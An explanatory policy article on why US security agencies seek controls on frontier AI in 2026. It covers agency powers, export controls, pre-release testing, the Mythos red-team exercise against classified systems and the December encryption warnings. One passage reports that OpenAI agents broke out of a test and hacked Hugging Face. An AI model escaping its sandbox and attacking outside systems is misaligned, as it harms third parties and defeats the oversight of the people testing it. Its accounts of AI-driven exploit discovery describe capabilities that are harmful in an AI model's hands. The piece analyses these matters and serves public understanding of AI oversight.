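# National security motives for regulating frontier AI

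## Which agencies are involved and what they can control

National security regulation of AI consists of the rules, agreements and informal arrangements a government uses to try to keep the most capable AI models from harming its security or strengthening its rivals. In the United States, it at first dealt mainly with hardware, and the Commerce Department decided which foreign buyers could have the chips that train large models. In 2026 it extended to the models themselves, because some of them had become very good at breaking into computers. Intelligence and cybersecurity officials now help decide when a company releases a product, and they are among the strongest advocates for controls in government.

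The National Security Agency (NSA) judges which models are dangerous enough for special handling, but it has no legal power to stop a company from releasing one. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau can stop technology from going abroad, but it does not specialize in hacking. Many disputes about who should oversee frontier AI stem from this gap between expertise and authority.

### Basic terms

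A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in 2023 but no longer is. Claude Mythos Preview, from the American company Anthropic, was one in April 2026. Because the models that qualify keep changing, the term is awkward to use in a legal text, and people who write rules look for something they can measure. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield defines frontier systems as those that took more computing power to train than any before them and that may also threaten national security.

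Offensive cyber capability is a model's ability to find weaknesses in computer systems and use them to break in, alone or with a human operator. For example, a model might read a web browser's code, find an error that nobody has reported (a vulnerability), and write a web page that uses the error to take over any computer that opens it (an exploit). According to a House Republican Policy Committee briefing note, AI models can now find unknown vulnerabilities, write working exploits and carry out complex operations with little human help. Defenders want much of the same skill because they can't repair a flaw they don't know about.

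Pre-release testing means a government or outside evaluator examines a model before its developer releases it. For example, an evaluator might build a copy of a company's network and record how far an unreleased model gets in attacking it. Licensing goes further by legally barring a developer from releasing a model without government approval, much as a rocket company needs approval before a launch. No federal law requires this for AI models.

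An export control is a legal restriction on passing goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign persons. For example, an American firm needs a licence from the Commerce Department to sell its most advanced AI chips to a buyer in China. A foreign engineer working in California can count as a foreign person, so an export can happen without anything crossing a border. Most export controls are general rules, but the department can also send a company an "is-informed" letter telling it that it needs a licence for a named item.

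Training a model sets the billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what it produces. Some companies, such as China's DeepSeek, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. After release, the developer cannot withdraw the model or see what people do with their copies. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and sell access, so they can still cut off a customer or add a safeguard later.

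### What each agency does and whom it answers to

The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The NSA's *Our Mission* page lists two tasks: signals intelligence, which is the interception of foreign communications, and cybersecurity, which here means protecting "national security systems". These are the computers the federal government uses for intelligence, cryptography, military command and weapons. The NSA's director has formal authority over their security. According to the NSA, President Joe Biden widened that authority in a January 2022 memorandum. It does not extend to a private company's AI model.

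The director of the National Security Agency answers to the secretary of defense and coordinates with the director of national intelligence, according to the Center for Presidential Transition's *Director of the National Security Agency*. The same officer commands US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in foreign networks. SecurityWeek's *Senate Confirms Joshua Rudd to Lead NSA and US Cyber Command* reports that Rudd, an army lieutenant general, was confirmed by 71 votes to 29 after the post had been vacant for nearly a year. The person in both jobs has reasons to want a newly found security flaw repaired, but also reasons to keep it secret and use it abroad. Since June 2026, under the White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director has also decided which AI models are "covered frontier models", meaning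 that they exceed a classified threshold of cyber capability.

The director of national intelligence oversees the intelligence agencies and reports to the president, but has no power to regulate companies. The current director, Jay Clayton, gained a large role in AI policy on 4 October 2026, when President Donald Trump put him in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). ABC News reported in *Jay Clayton to lead a new federal AI task force* (2026) that the other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, and that the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump did not say what powers it would have, as The News International noted in *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Without a new statute, it can only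 coordinate powers that its members' agencies already hold.

The Pentagon matters to AI developers mainly as a customer that can write conditions into its contracts. It also defends its own networks.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, handles civilian cyber defence. It can issue binding operational directives, which civilian federal agencies must obey. It also advises the private and local organisations that run power, water, hospitals and similar services, but mostly cannot give them orders. Executive Order 14409 assigned it to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for their own defence.

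The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, works in the White House, advises the president and coordinates the agencies' cyber policy. The NSA's director must consult him before declaring a model "covered". The Treasury is responsible for the financial sector's security, and the June order put it in charge of forming a voluntary clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can pool their searches for vulnerabilities, check what they find and agree on what to repair first.

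The last two agencies are both in the Commerce Department. The Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces export controls, and violators face legal penalties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models but cannot require developers to hand them over. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory. CAISI began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and its newest name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

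CAISI is small for its task. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It is also unclear whom it answers to. Formally, it reports through NIST to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. But Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that Lutnick invited Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to co-manage the centre from about April 2026. The report also said that the White House was planning in October to have three of the centre's senior officials report to those two men. Both accounts rely on unnamed officials.

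### Where a government can act

A government can intervene at several stages between the manufacture of chips and the release of a model to users. The table shows which federal agencies are involved at each stage and what they can control, as of late 2026.

| Point of control | What a government can do there | Who holds legal power in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Refuse or license exports of advanced processors | Bureau of Industry and Security |
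| Training | Demand notice, reports or prior approval | No agency under a standing AI rule; Commerce had a reporting power until January 2025 |
| Storage of the parameters | Set security standards against theft | No agency sets them for private developers; the Justice Department can prosecute thieves |
| Testing | Measure what the model can do | No agency can compel it; CAISI and the NSA depend on the developer's consent |
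| Release | Delay, limit or forbid it | No agency; Executive Order 14409 disclaims licensing |
| Foreign access | Bar foreign states, firms or individuals | Bureau of Industry and Security, by rule or is-informed letter |
| Use | Punish misuse; set terms for the government's own use | Justice Department under criminal law; CISA for civilian agencies' networks; Pentagon by contract |

The government's binding powers apply before a developer trains a model, after the developer releases it, and at the border. The government mostly relies on voluntary cooperation when it wants to influence how developers train, store, test and release their models.

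Belfield argues that training is an attractive place to intervene because so few firms can train frontier models. Belfield counts five to ten companies that matter, and many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers. By comparison, sensitive goods in the nuclear trade have between six and fifty-nine manufacturers each. Belfield suggests that mild duties could become stricter over time, with notice of a training run becoming a risk assessment and then prior approval, and a duty to share test results becoming a power to hold back a release. The scheme assumes that frontier models will continue to need enormous amounts of computing. Belfield concedes that it would lose much of its appeal if better algorithms made the models cheap to train or if developers could spread training over many small sites.

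Secure storage of model weights gets less attention than model release but may matter as much, because a thief who copies the weights has the model permanently. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for AI developers. Belfield reports that in 2024 no company reached the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Companies may need help from their own country's intelligence agencies to reach the upper levels, which are meant to withstand a foreign state, so even a developer that dislikes regulation has a reason to talk to the NSA.

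### From the 2023 order to spring 2026

The federal government once placed binding duties on frontier developers through Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Office of the President, 2023), which Biden signed in October 2023. It covered "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of the danger: helping non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyber attacks by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities; and escaping human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

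Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from anyone building such a model or planning to. Developers did not need permission, but they had to describe their training plans, say who held the weights and how they were protected, and hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. Until NIST wrote guidance for these tests, developers had to report any they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and exploits, influence over events, and self-replication. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence.

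The order set a provisional reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs while training a model. That is about five times the 2 × 10²⁵ operations used to train GPT-4, by Belfield's figure. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of computing clusters also had to report if a cluster could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second, which at full speed would reach 10²⁶ in just under twelve days. Biden also told the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on rented machines. Those rules rested on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

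Regulators worry about hacking and biological threats, but Belfield says they count computing operations because a developer knows roughly how many a training run will take before it starts. They would prefer to go by what a model can do, but they often learn that only after training or even after release. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA instead measures cyber capability directly. This is closer to what officials care about, but it requires a finished model. By then, the developer may have spent months on it, and its weights could be stolen.

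Trump repealed Biden's order in January 2025. *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, an account by the law firm McDermott, describes what the administration did next. An order of 23 January 2025 aimed to remove barriers to AI development, and an action plan in July opposed "red tape and onerous regulation". In December, another order opposed state AI laws and provided for a task force to challenge them in court.

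The testing continued because it had never depended on the reporting duty. In August 2024, the AI Safety Institute signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic that promised it access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute kept evaluating models under its new name and published an assessment of DeepSeek, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Many had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI once Trump took office.

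The issue became urgent in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, a small group of companies that run critical infrastructure get the model before anyone else and use it to search widely used software for vulnerabilities. They have reportedly found thousands, which the software's makers can repair before they become public. Organisations with such early or exclusive access are called trusted partners. OpenAI has also released a cybersecurity model to vetted partners only. No federal rule required either company to restrict access, and no agency chose the partners.

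On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and Axios reported that it had renegotiated its older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards weakened or removed, so that evaluators can test capabilities the safeguards might hide. The agreements allow classified work, and experts from other agencies may take part. Axios noted that reports had appeared a day earlier that the White House was considering clearance of new models before release, an idea it would have dismissed a year before.

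The centre that was to do this work had unstable leadership. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was its director in April, reportedly for four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months.

### Main events since April 2026

- April: Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations and starts Project Glasswing.
- 5 May: CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
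- Late May: Trump declines to sign a draft order that would give the government 90 days of early access to models.
- 2 June: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, with voluntary early access of up to 30 days.
- June: The Commerce Department applies export controls to a frontier model by letter.
- 25 June: A House committee advances a bill to put CAISI into law, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).
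- July: Fall resigns and NIST's director takes over as acting head, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026).
- August: Members of Congress ask why CAISI has stopped publishing its evaluations.
- 29 September: The White House presents a new order and a voluntary industry accord, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).
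- 4 October: Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force under Clayton.
- 12 October: Reuters relays the plan to have three CAISSI officials report to the White House.
- 8 November: ABC News carries a report that a White House office informally oversees CAISSI officials.

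## The security agencies' case for controls

Security officials treat the most capable models as tools for breaking into computers. Whoever gets such a tool first has an advantage until everyone else repairs their systems, so officials want the government involved before a model reaches the public. They have at least five reasons, which call for different controls and sometimes conflict. Officials state some of these reasons openly, while others are partly inferences from what the agencies do.

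| Motive | Controls it favours | How openly officials state it |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals and weaker states gain skills that used to be scarce | Pre-release testing, delayed release, limits on what customers can do | Openly |
| The government's own networks are exposed | Early access for the people who defend them | Openly in general, with the details secret |
| Rival states could steal, copy or rent the model | Security for stored weights, limits on foreign access | Openly |
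| The agencies want to use the model first | Early access, contracts that stop a developer from withdrawing it | Openly for military and intelligence use; the wish to keep flaws secret for spying is an inference |
| The agencies don't want a capability to surprise them | Notice of new capabilities, incident reporting, testing | Partly, through orders about testing and intelligence collection |

The fullest public account of these aims is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, three days after Executive Order 14409. It gives orders to the military and intelligence agencies and imposes no direct duties on AI developers. Most of it is about speeding up the government's use of advanced models, and one paragraph covers protecting American developers from theft. Trump left "sensitive national security issues" to a classified annex,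 due within 90 days, so the public text may omit some of what the agencies care about most.

Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) presents the memorandum chiefly as an attempt to speed up adoption, with protection against foreign theft as a second aim. The arms-control analyst Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, instead reads it together with the executive order as a sign of "a more cautious, custodial stance". The memorandum's text fits the first reading better. The caution Klare describes comes mainly from the executive order, and Klare is inferring what the administration wants.

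### Scarce skills become common

Finding an unknown flaw in widely used software and writing a reliable exploit for it used to take specialists weeks or months. Few criminal groups or small states had these specialists, which gave everyone else some protection. If a model can do the work on request, an attacker no longer needs a specialist, though they still need a target and a reason to attack it.

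Defenders can use the same model, but they have more to do than an attacker, who needs only one flaw that works. The software's maker has to confirm each flaw, write a patch, check that it breaks nothing else and get it onto every machine that runs the program. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, models like Mythos can reveal targets faster than defenders can fix them. Anthropic hoped that Project Glasswing, with about 150 participants, would give defenders a head start.

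Officials who worry about a model's ability to find software flaws want it tested before release, and the release delayed if it has that ability. The delay helps only to the extent that people repair flaws during it. If the model's early users find thousands of flaws and the software's makers repair a few hundred, the rest will remain when the model is released.

Security agencies may also want limits on what ordinary customers can do with a model after release. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that the NSA is considering such limits for cryptography, the mathematics of keeping data secret (*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, The Jerusalem Post). OpenAI and Anthropic have already restricted their customers' ability to search for weaknesses in widely used encryption.

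The same arguments cover biological and chemical weapons because these also depend on scarce expertise. A model that coaches a novice through a difficult laboratory procedure would remove that shortage, much as a hacking model removes the shortage of skilled hackers. Biden's 2023 order therefore listed help with such weapons alongside automated hacking. In 2026 the emphasis shifted toward cyber capability. The NSA's threshold for a covered frontier model measures only that, and the public text of Trump's June memorandum doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons.

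The memorandum gives no reason for the omission, but several are plausible. Evaluators can test a complete cyber attack on a copy of a network. They cannot safely do the equivalent with a pathogen, so they rely on substitutes such as written questions about laboratory work. A model can also carry out most of a cyber attack itself, whereas someone building a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Mythos had found real flaws in everyday software, which gave officials an immediate problem. These differences make the cyber threat easier to demonstrate, though they do not make a biological attack less deadly. The NSA also already employs people who understand cyber threats.

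### The government's own networks

Government offices run much of the same commercial software as everyone else, so a flaw in a common program can let attackers into their computers too. The NSA's director would have to answer for a break-in to the most sensitive of those computers.

Government network defenders want access to a model early enough to test their own systems with it and fix the weaknesses before a hostile intelligence service can use it to find them. A published test score is of limited use to them because they can't tell from it which of the government's machines are weak. This reason for early access applies even if they have no objection to the model's release.

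The best-known evidence for this motive is a remark by Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. At a hearing on 11 June 2026, Warner relayed an account from General Rudd, the NSA's director, that Mythos had got into "almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours". Warner was arguing for mandatory pre-release testing, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. Tom's Hardware reported that The Economist quoted the remark on 14 June. People on social media then turned it into a claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach.

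The reports agree that Warner was describing a controlled exercise, not a break-in by an outsider, but they differ on who ran it. Straight Arrow mentions red teams and says the NSA reportedly used Mythos to probe its own classified networks. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* says Anthropic's team took part alongside the agency.

The reports also differ on whose systems Mythos entered. Tom's Hardware says they belonged to the NSA, while Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* says the NSA and Cyber Command both managed them. Warner referred to them only as "our" systems. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*, no government agency had publicly confirmed the claim or disclosed which systems were involved.

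Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, was among the first to warn against taking the quotation literally. Joshi wrote on X that the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions", and that leaving out such caveats had been a mistake. Joshi was judging what was likely and did not claim to have seen the test results.

An unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more specific correction, relayed by TechRadar, that Mythos had found vulnerabilities within hours. That is a smaller claim than Warner's, because an intruder still has to exploit a vulnerability and reach something valuable. If the official is right, Rudd or Warner may have shortened "found ways in" to "broke in".

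How much the exercise proved depends on whether the testers gave Mythos a starting point inside the classified networks, which agencies normally keep apart from the public internet. It also depends on how much help Mythos had from people and other software, how many systems the testers tried it on, and how long a skilled human team would have needed. Human red teams also get into well-defended networks, so the alarming parts of Warner's account are the speed and the number of systems, but he gives no figure for either.

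Warner's remark is therefore good evidence that the exercise alarmed someone senior, but much weaker evidence of what Mythos could do to a defended network from outside. Public tests of the model are a better guide to that. The Trump administration restricted foreign access to Mythos a day after Warner spoke, and some outlets inferred from the timing that the exercise helped explain the decision.

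### Theft, copying and rental

A rival state can benefit from an American model in several ways. It can steal the weights and run the model on its own computers, without the developer's safeguards. It can distill the model by sending it a very large number of questions and training a cheaper model on the answers. Or it can rent the model by opening an ordinary customer account, perhaps through a front company.

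Each method needs a different defence. Better storage security makes theft harder but does little about distillation, because the copier only needs the model's answers. To stop distillation and rental, a developer has to know who its customers are and notice unusual use. A spy inside the company could get around both kinds of protection.

The NSA said on 8 December 2026 that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" AI companies' "models, research, and people", according to Lotz (2026), *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*. The passages Lotz quotes don't name a country or describe a particular theft. Lotz also links to a more specific federal cybersecurity advisory from September, which dealt with distillation by China-based AI companies.

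In the June memorandum, Trump had already told the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to offer developers help within 120 days. The White House text lists shared intelligence about threats, joint red-team exercises, help with vetting staff, and better physical and digital security for data centres. It also suggests technical support of the kind defence contractors receive. The help is for "willing" companies, so a developer that thinks its own security is good enough can decline.

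On 12 June the US administration issued an export-control directive that required Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its most advanced models, whether in the United States or abroad. Straight Arrow reported that the company said it would have to suspend access for all customers to comply. The directive also cut off Britain's AI Security Institute, a leading government tester of such models. IBTimes UK reported that the directive surprised the governments of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, although all four share intelligence closely with the United States.

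Keeping a model from rivals conflicts with repairing software before criminals attack it. Repairs go faster when more defenders, including foreign ones, have the model, because the same programs run in London and Washington. But each additional user is another person whom a spy could recruit or whose account a thief could steal. An official who worries mainly about China will want a shorter list of trusted partners than one who worries mainly about criminals.

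### First use

The agencies also want the models for their own work. Trump's memorandum orders them to make the most advanced frontier models widely available to national security staff "without delay" and to change their purchasing rules within 120 days so that these staff no longer lag behind the public. It also calls for secure computing centres, a range for testing AI, and shared collections of data and models. Its stated aim is "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries" in both intelligence work and warfare.

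Trump also wants assurance that the tools will keep working. Agencies must use contract terms or other means to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time. A developer that wants to cut off users who break its rules would have to negotiate that with the Pentagon.

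Early access is especially valuable for hacking. Suppose a new model finds a flaw in an operating system used around the world. The NSA could tell the manufacturer, which would protect American computers, or it could say nothing and use the flaw to enter foreign ones. The flaw is useful for spying only until someone repairs it, and keeping it secret becomes riskier as other people get models that can find it. An agency planning to spy with such a model therefore gains from having it before everyone else and from keeping its findings secret.

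Officials have openly said that they want AI for intelligence and military operations. Trump's public text does not say that the government should delay a model's release to preserve its own supply of unrepaired flaws. That further motive is inferred from the NSA's double role, which gives it a conflict of interest when it tests tools it also wants to use. The inference is reasonable, but the same actions usually fit an innocent explanation too. For example, the NSA is considering requiring a "first look" at significant AI code-breaking results, according to the Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, and it could want this either to warn people or to read their messages.

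Delayed release can therefore serve opposite purposes. If the NSA shares what it learns during the delay, software makers repair flaws and the public is safer when the model comes out. The public waits just as long but gains little if the agency keeps the results to itself. Officials who want to use new models first also have a reason to want faster development, because it gives them access sooner. An agency with this motive might want companies to build models quickly, delay their release, and disclose little in the meantime.

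### Avoiding surprise

If the NSA learns what a model can do on the day it is released, the agency has no time to check its networks or warn anyone, and some defences take years to change. The developer usually knows first, because it sees the model's abilities grow during training and internal testing. Officials who fear surprise want to learn of a new capability when the developer does, and to hear about accidents and near misses.

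Official documents record part of this motive. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA assesses models' cyber capabilities whether or not their developers join the voluntary programme. In the memorandum, Trump told the director of national intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information about foreign AI, since a surprise could also come from abroad. The Pentagon, through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence had to submit standard methods for testing AI. Incident reporting is less developed. The White House text defines "AI incident response", but its public part never uses the term again and does not require companies to report anything.

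Companies sometimes volunteer this kind of information. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. Private conversations about it had been going on since the summer. The labs had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause the work.

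Asking developers to stop work when they report a discovery could make later warnings less likely, because it gives them a reason to report late or describe their findings in milder terms. An agency that wants early notice has to make disclosure fairly painless, which can conflict with acting on reports to contain a capability. A legal duty to report would ease this problem, but the government would still depend on companies to recognise which results matter.

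### The cryptography warning of December 2026

The encryption discoveries became public within a week, and officials had to act on several of these motives at once. Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret. It relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. A much faster way to solve them would weaken every product that uses the method, whereas a flaw in one program can be fixed with a single repair. Replacing the method can take years, and some equipment can never be updated to use a new one.

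On 30 November Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on two post-quantum encryption standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that independent cryptographers said the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks that are already impractical. But Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run.

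Two days later, the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office issued a joint statement. They said AI companies had told the government about new findings that affect "the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told the operators of the government's most sensitive systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The agency reasoned that adversaries are already storing encrypted data they hope to read later, so a secret sent today needs protection from any attack that exists while the secret still matters.

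The guidance told operators to find and remove several unapproved methods, including some that protect websites, sign software and secure cryptocurrencies. It did not say that anyone had broken these methods. For systems that can't yet change, the NSA suggested larger versions of established methods as a stopgap. New purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also urged organisations with sensitive data to move faster, but advised most others to take a "measured approach".

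The warning was puzzling at first, because the NSA was sending people towards the standards that Anthropic had just called into question. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet today, and that these did not affect the newer standards. The private disclosures were therefore probably separate from the attack Anthropic had published. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statement as part of a coordinated effort by the companies and the administration to calm people after conflicting warnings had rattled markets. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that outside experts had already said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

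The public warning helped defenders, because people can't replace a weak method unless they know they should. Rivals also learned from it that the mathematics was worth attacking. VandeHei reported that officials privately worried China could steal the companies' work and use it to make its own progress. Reuters' sources said that, at the NSA's request, Google had nearly halted its cryptography research in November and Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October. They said the agency was also considering security clearances for AI industry workers who do sensitive cryptographic work. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

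OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the government's role and said it was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field. In *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, Geller (2026) reports that others in industry and independent experts argued that controls on research would harm national security. Defenders need the research too, because a pause in the United States leaves them knowing less about which methods are weak. A pause gives them time only if foreign researchers are well behind, and one objection in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) was that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

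VandeHei also reported that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei did not name the models or the people who described these decisions. On 8 December the NSA replied that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" and wanted American companies to develop their technology "at full speed". *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) pointed out that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. Both accounts could be true, since an agency can ask for a halt to one line of research and still want everything else built as fast as possible.

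## The deregulatory and market case inside government

Officials who oppose binding controls on AI developers also cite national security. The security agencies worry about what a powerful model can do to computer systems, while these officials worry more that China will build the best models if the government slows American companies down. The most prominent is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI and crypto "czar" and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. President Trump shares many of Sacks's views.

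The deregulatory position is that government should place as few binding rules as possible on AI developers. The market-oriented position also rejects a regulator that approves models, but it relies on the courts to make developers pay for the harm they cause, a prospect that should make them careful. The two positions are compatible until a company asks for protection from lawsuits, which would lighten its burden but remove much of its reason to be careful.

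### The race with China

In a social media post on 21 September 2026, Trump dismissed fears that "AI is going to kill us" and compared them to warnings about climate change, which he also considers false (Johnson, 2026, *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*). He wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and said he would not "stifle Growth" in something bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

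In June, Sacks said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, that "every month counts", and that an "FDA for AI" could make it lose the race, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before anyone can sell it. If Sacks's estimate is right, a 90-day wait before each release would equal a third to a half of the American lead.

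That comparison probably overstates the harm from delay. A developer can train its next model while officials examine the last one, so the wait delays customers' access and the developer's revenue more than its research. The harm is greater if the developer needs that revenue to pay for the next model, or if reviews form a queue. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, support early government access but take the risk of a queue seriously. They cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months, and they doubt that CAISI has the resources to review so many.

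Some people who want to slow AI down accept part of Sacks's argument. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* concedes that if only American companies slowed down, the risk would come instead from Chinese models, which would eventually overtake American ones. It concludes that any practical plan to pace AI must include either holding back Chinese development or making a deal with China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, included both in a September essay calling for a slower pace. The race argument is therefore strongest against a slowdown that binds only American companies, and much weaker against a short security test that doesn't slow research.

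### Voluntary restraint and permanent agencies

Sacks accepts that models like Mythos are dangerous enough to justify better defences. But on his podcast in May he said that government approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because Anthropic and other companies were already keeping such models from the public. He accused "AI ideologues or doomers" of using Mythos to "create a permanent new infrastructure in Washington", according to an AFP report in The Standard.

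Sacks had a point about the spring of 2026, when Anthropic restricted Mythos without being ordered to. But the next company to build such a model might be short of money, less worried about hacking, or eager to publish the weights. Sacks's example shows that some developers can restrain themselves, but a rule would mainly matter for the others.

Companies can also lose control of a model before they decide whether to release it. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Holding a model back from customers would not prevent that kind of accident, and neither would a government review that starts after the company has finished its own tests. The incident is therefore awkward for Sacks, but it also weakens the case for the pre-release check he opposed.

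His other objection is that voluntary arrangements become more binding. In August he called a proposed industry body a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI", according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, most of whom have to join. Sacks expected an AI version to become compulsory too and its standards to disadvantage open models, whose developers have less income to pay for tests because they give their weights away.

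The fear that mild rules will grow into control over releases is plausible. Belfield, who supports regulation, openly suggests starting with mild duties that later become a power to hold back releases. An executive order's clause ruling out licensing doesn't bind later presidents. There are also signs that the government's role has grown since June. Johnson reports that events soon led the administration to supplement its voluntary order with an unpublished agreement on testing. If VandeHei is right that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, it already has something like a veto without any statute.

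This growth happened largely in private, which supports a reply Frazier and Rozenshtein made in May. They argue that blocking a formal process doesn't keep the government out, because officials still want access to dangerous models and get it through back channels, on terms they set case by case. They quote Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, who called this "opaque and essentially lawless". They also expect a government without a settled procedure to overreact after a serious attack. But having a procedure hasn't solved the problem. The administration issued its export-control directive to Anthropic only ten days after the June order.

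Opponents of regulation also suspect that companies asking for it are seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry bends its regulator to its own interests, for example by obtaining rules that only large firms can afford to follow. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. The International Center for Law & Economics argued in a submission to the White House science office that legal review and documentation are fixed costs, which burden small firms most, and that existing laws already cover most harms from AI.

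These costs are a good reason not to apply frontier rules to start-ups. They matter less for a rule that covers only a few companies spending billions of dollars on training. A company can profit from a regulation and still be right about the danger, so the accusation against Anthropic does little to settle whether Mythos needed special handling.

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, shares this worry about government growth from inside a security office. He told a Washington Post event on 1 October that once government enters the field directly, it tends to want to "adjust the dials", and that this is hard to reverse. He thought it would slow innovation that benefits the United States, according to *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026). In August he had told a security conference that overly prescriptive rules could be obsolete within 48 hours, CIO Dive (2026) reported.

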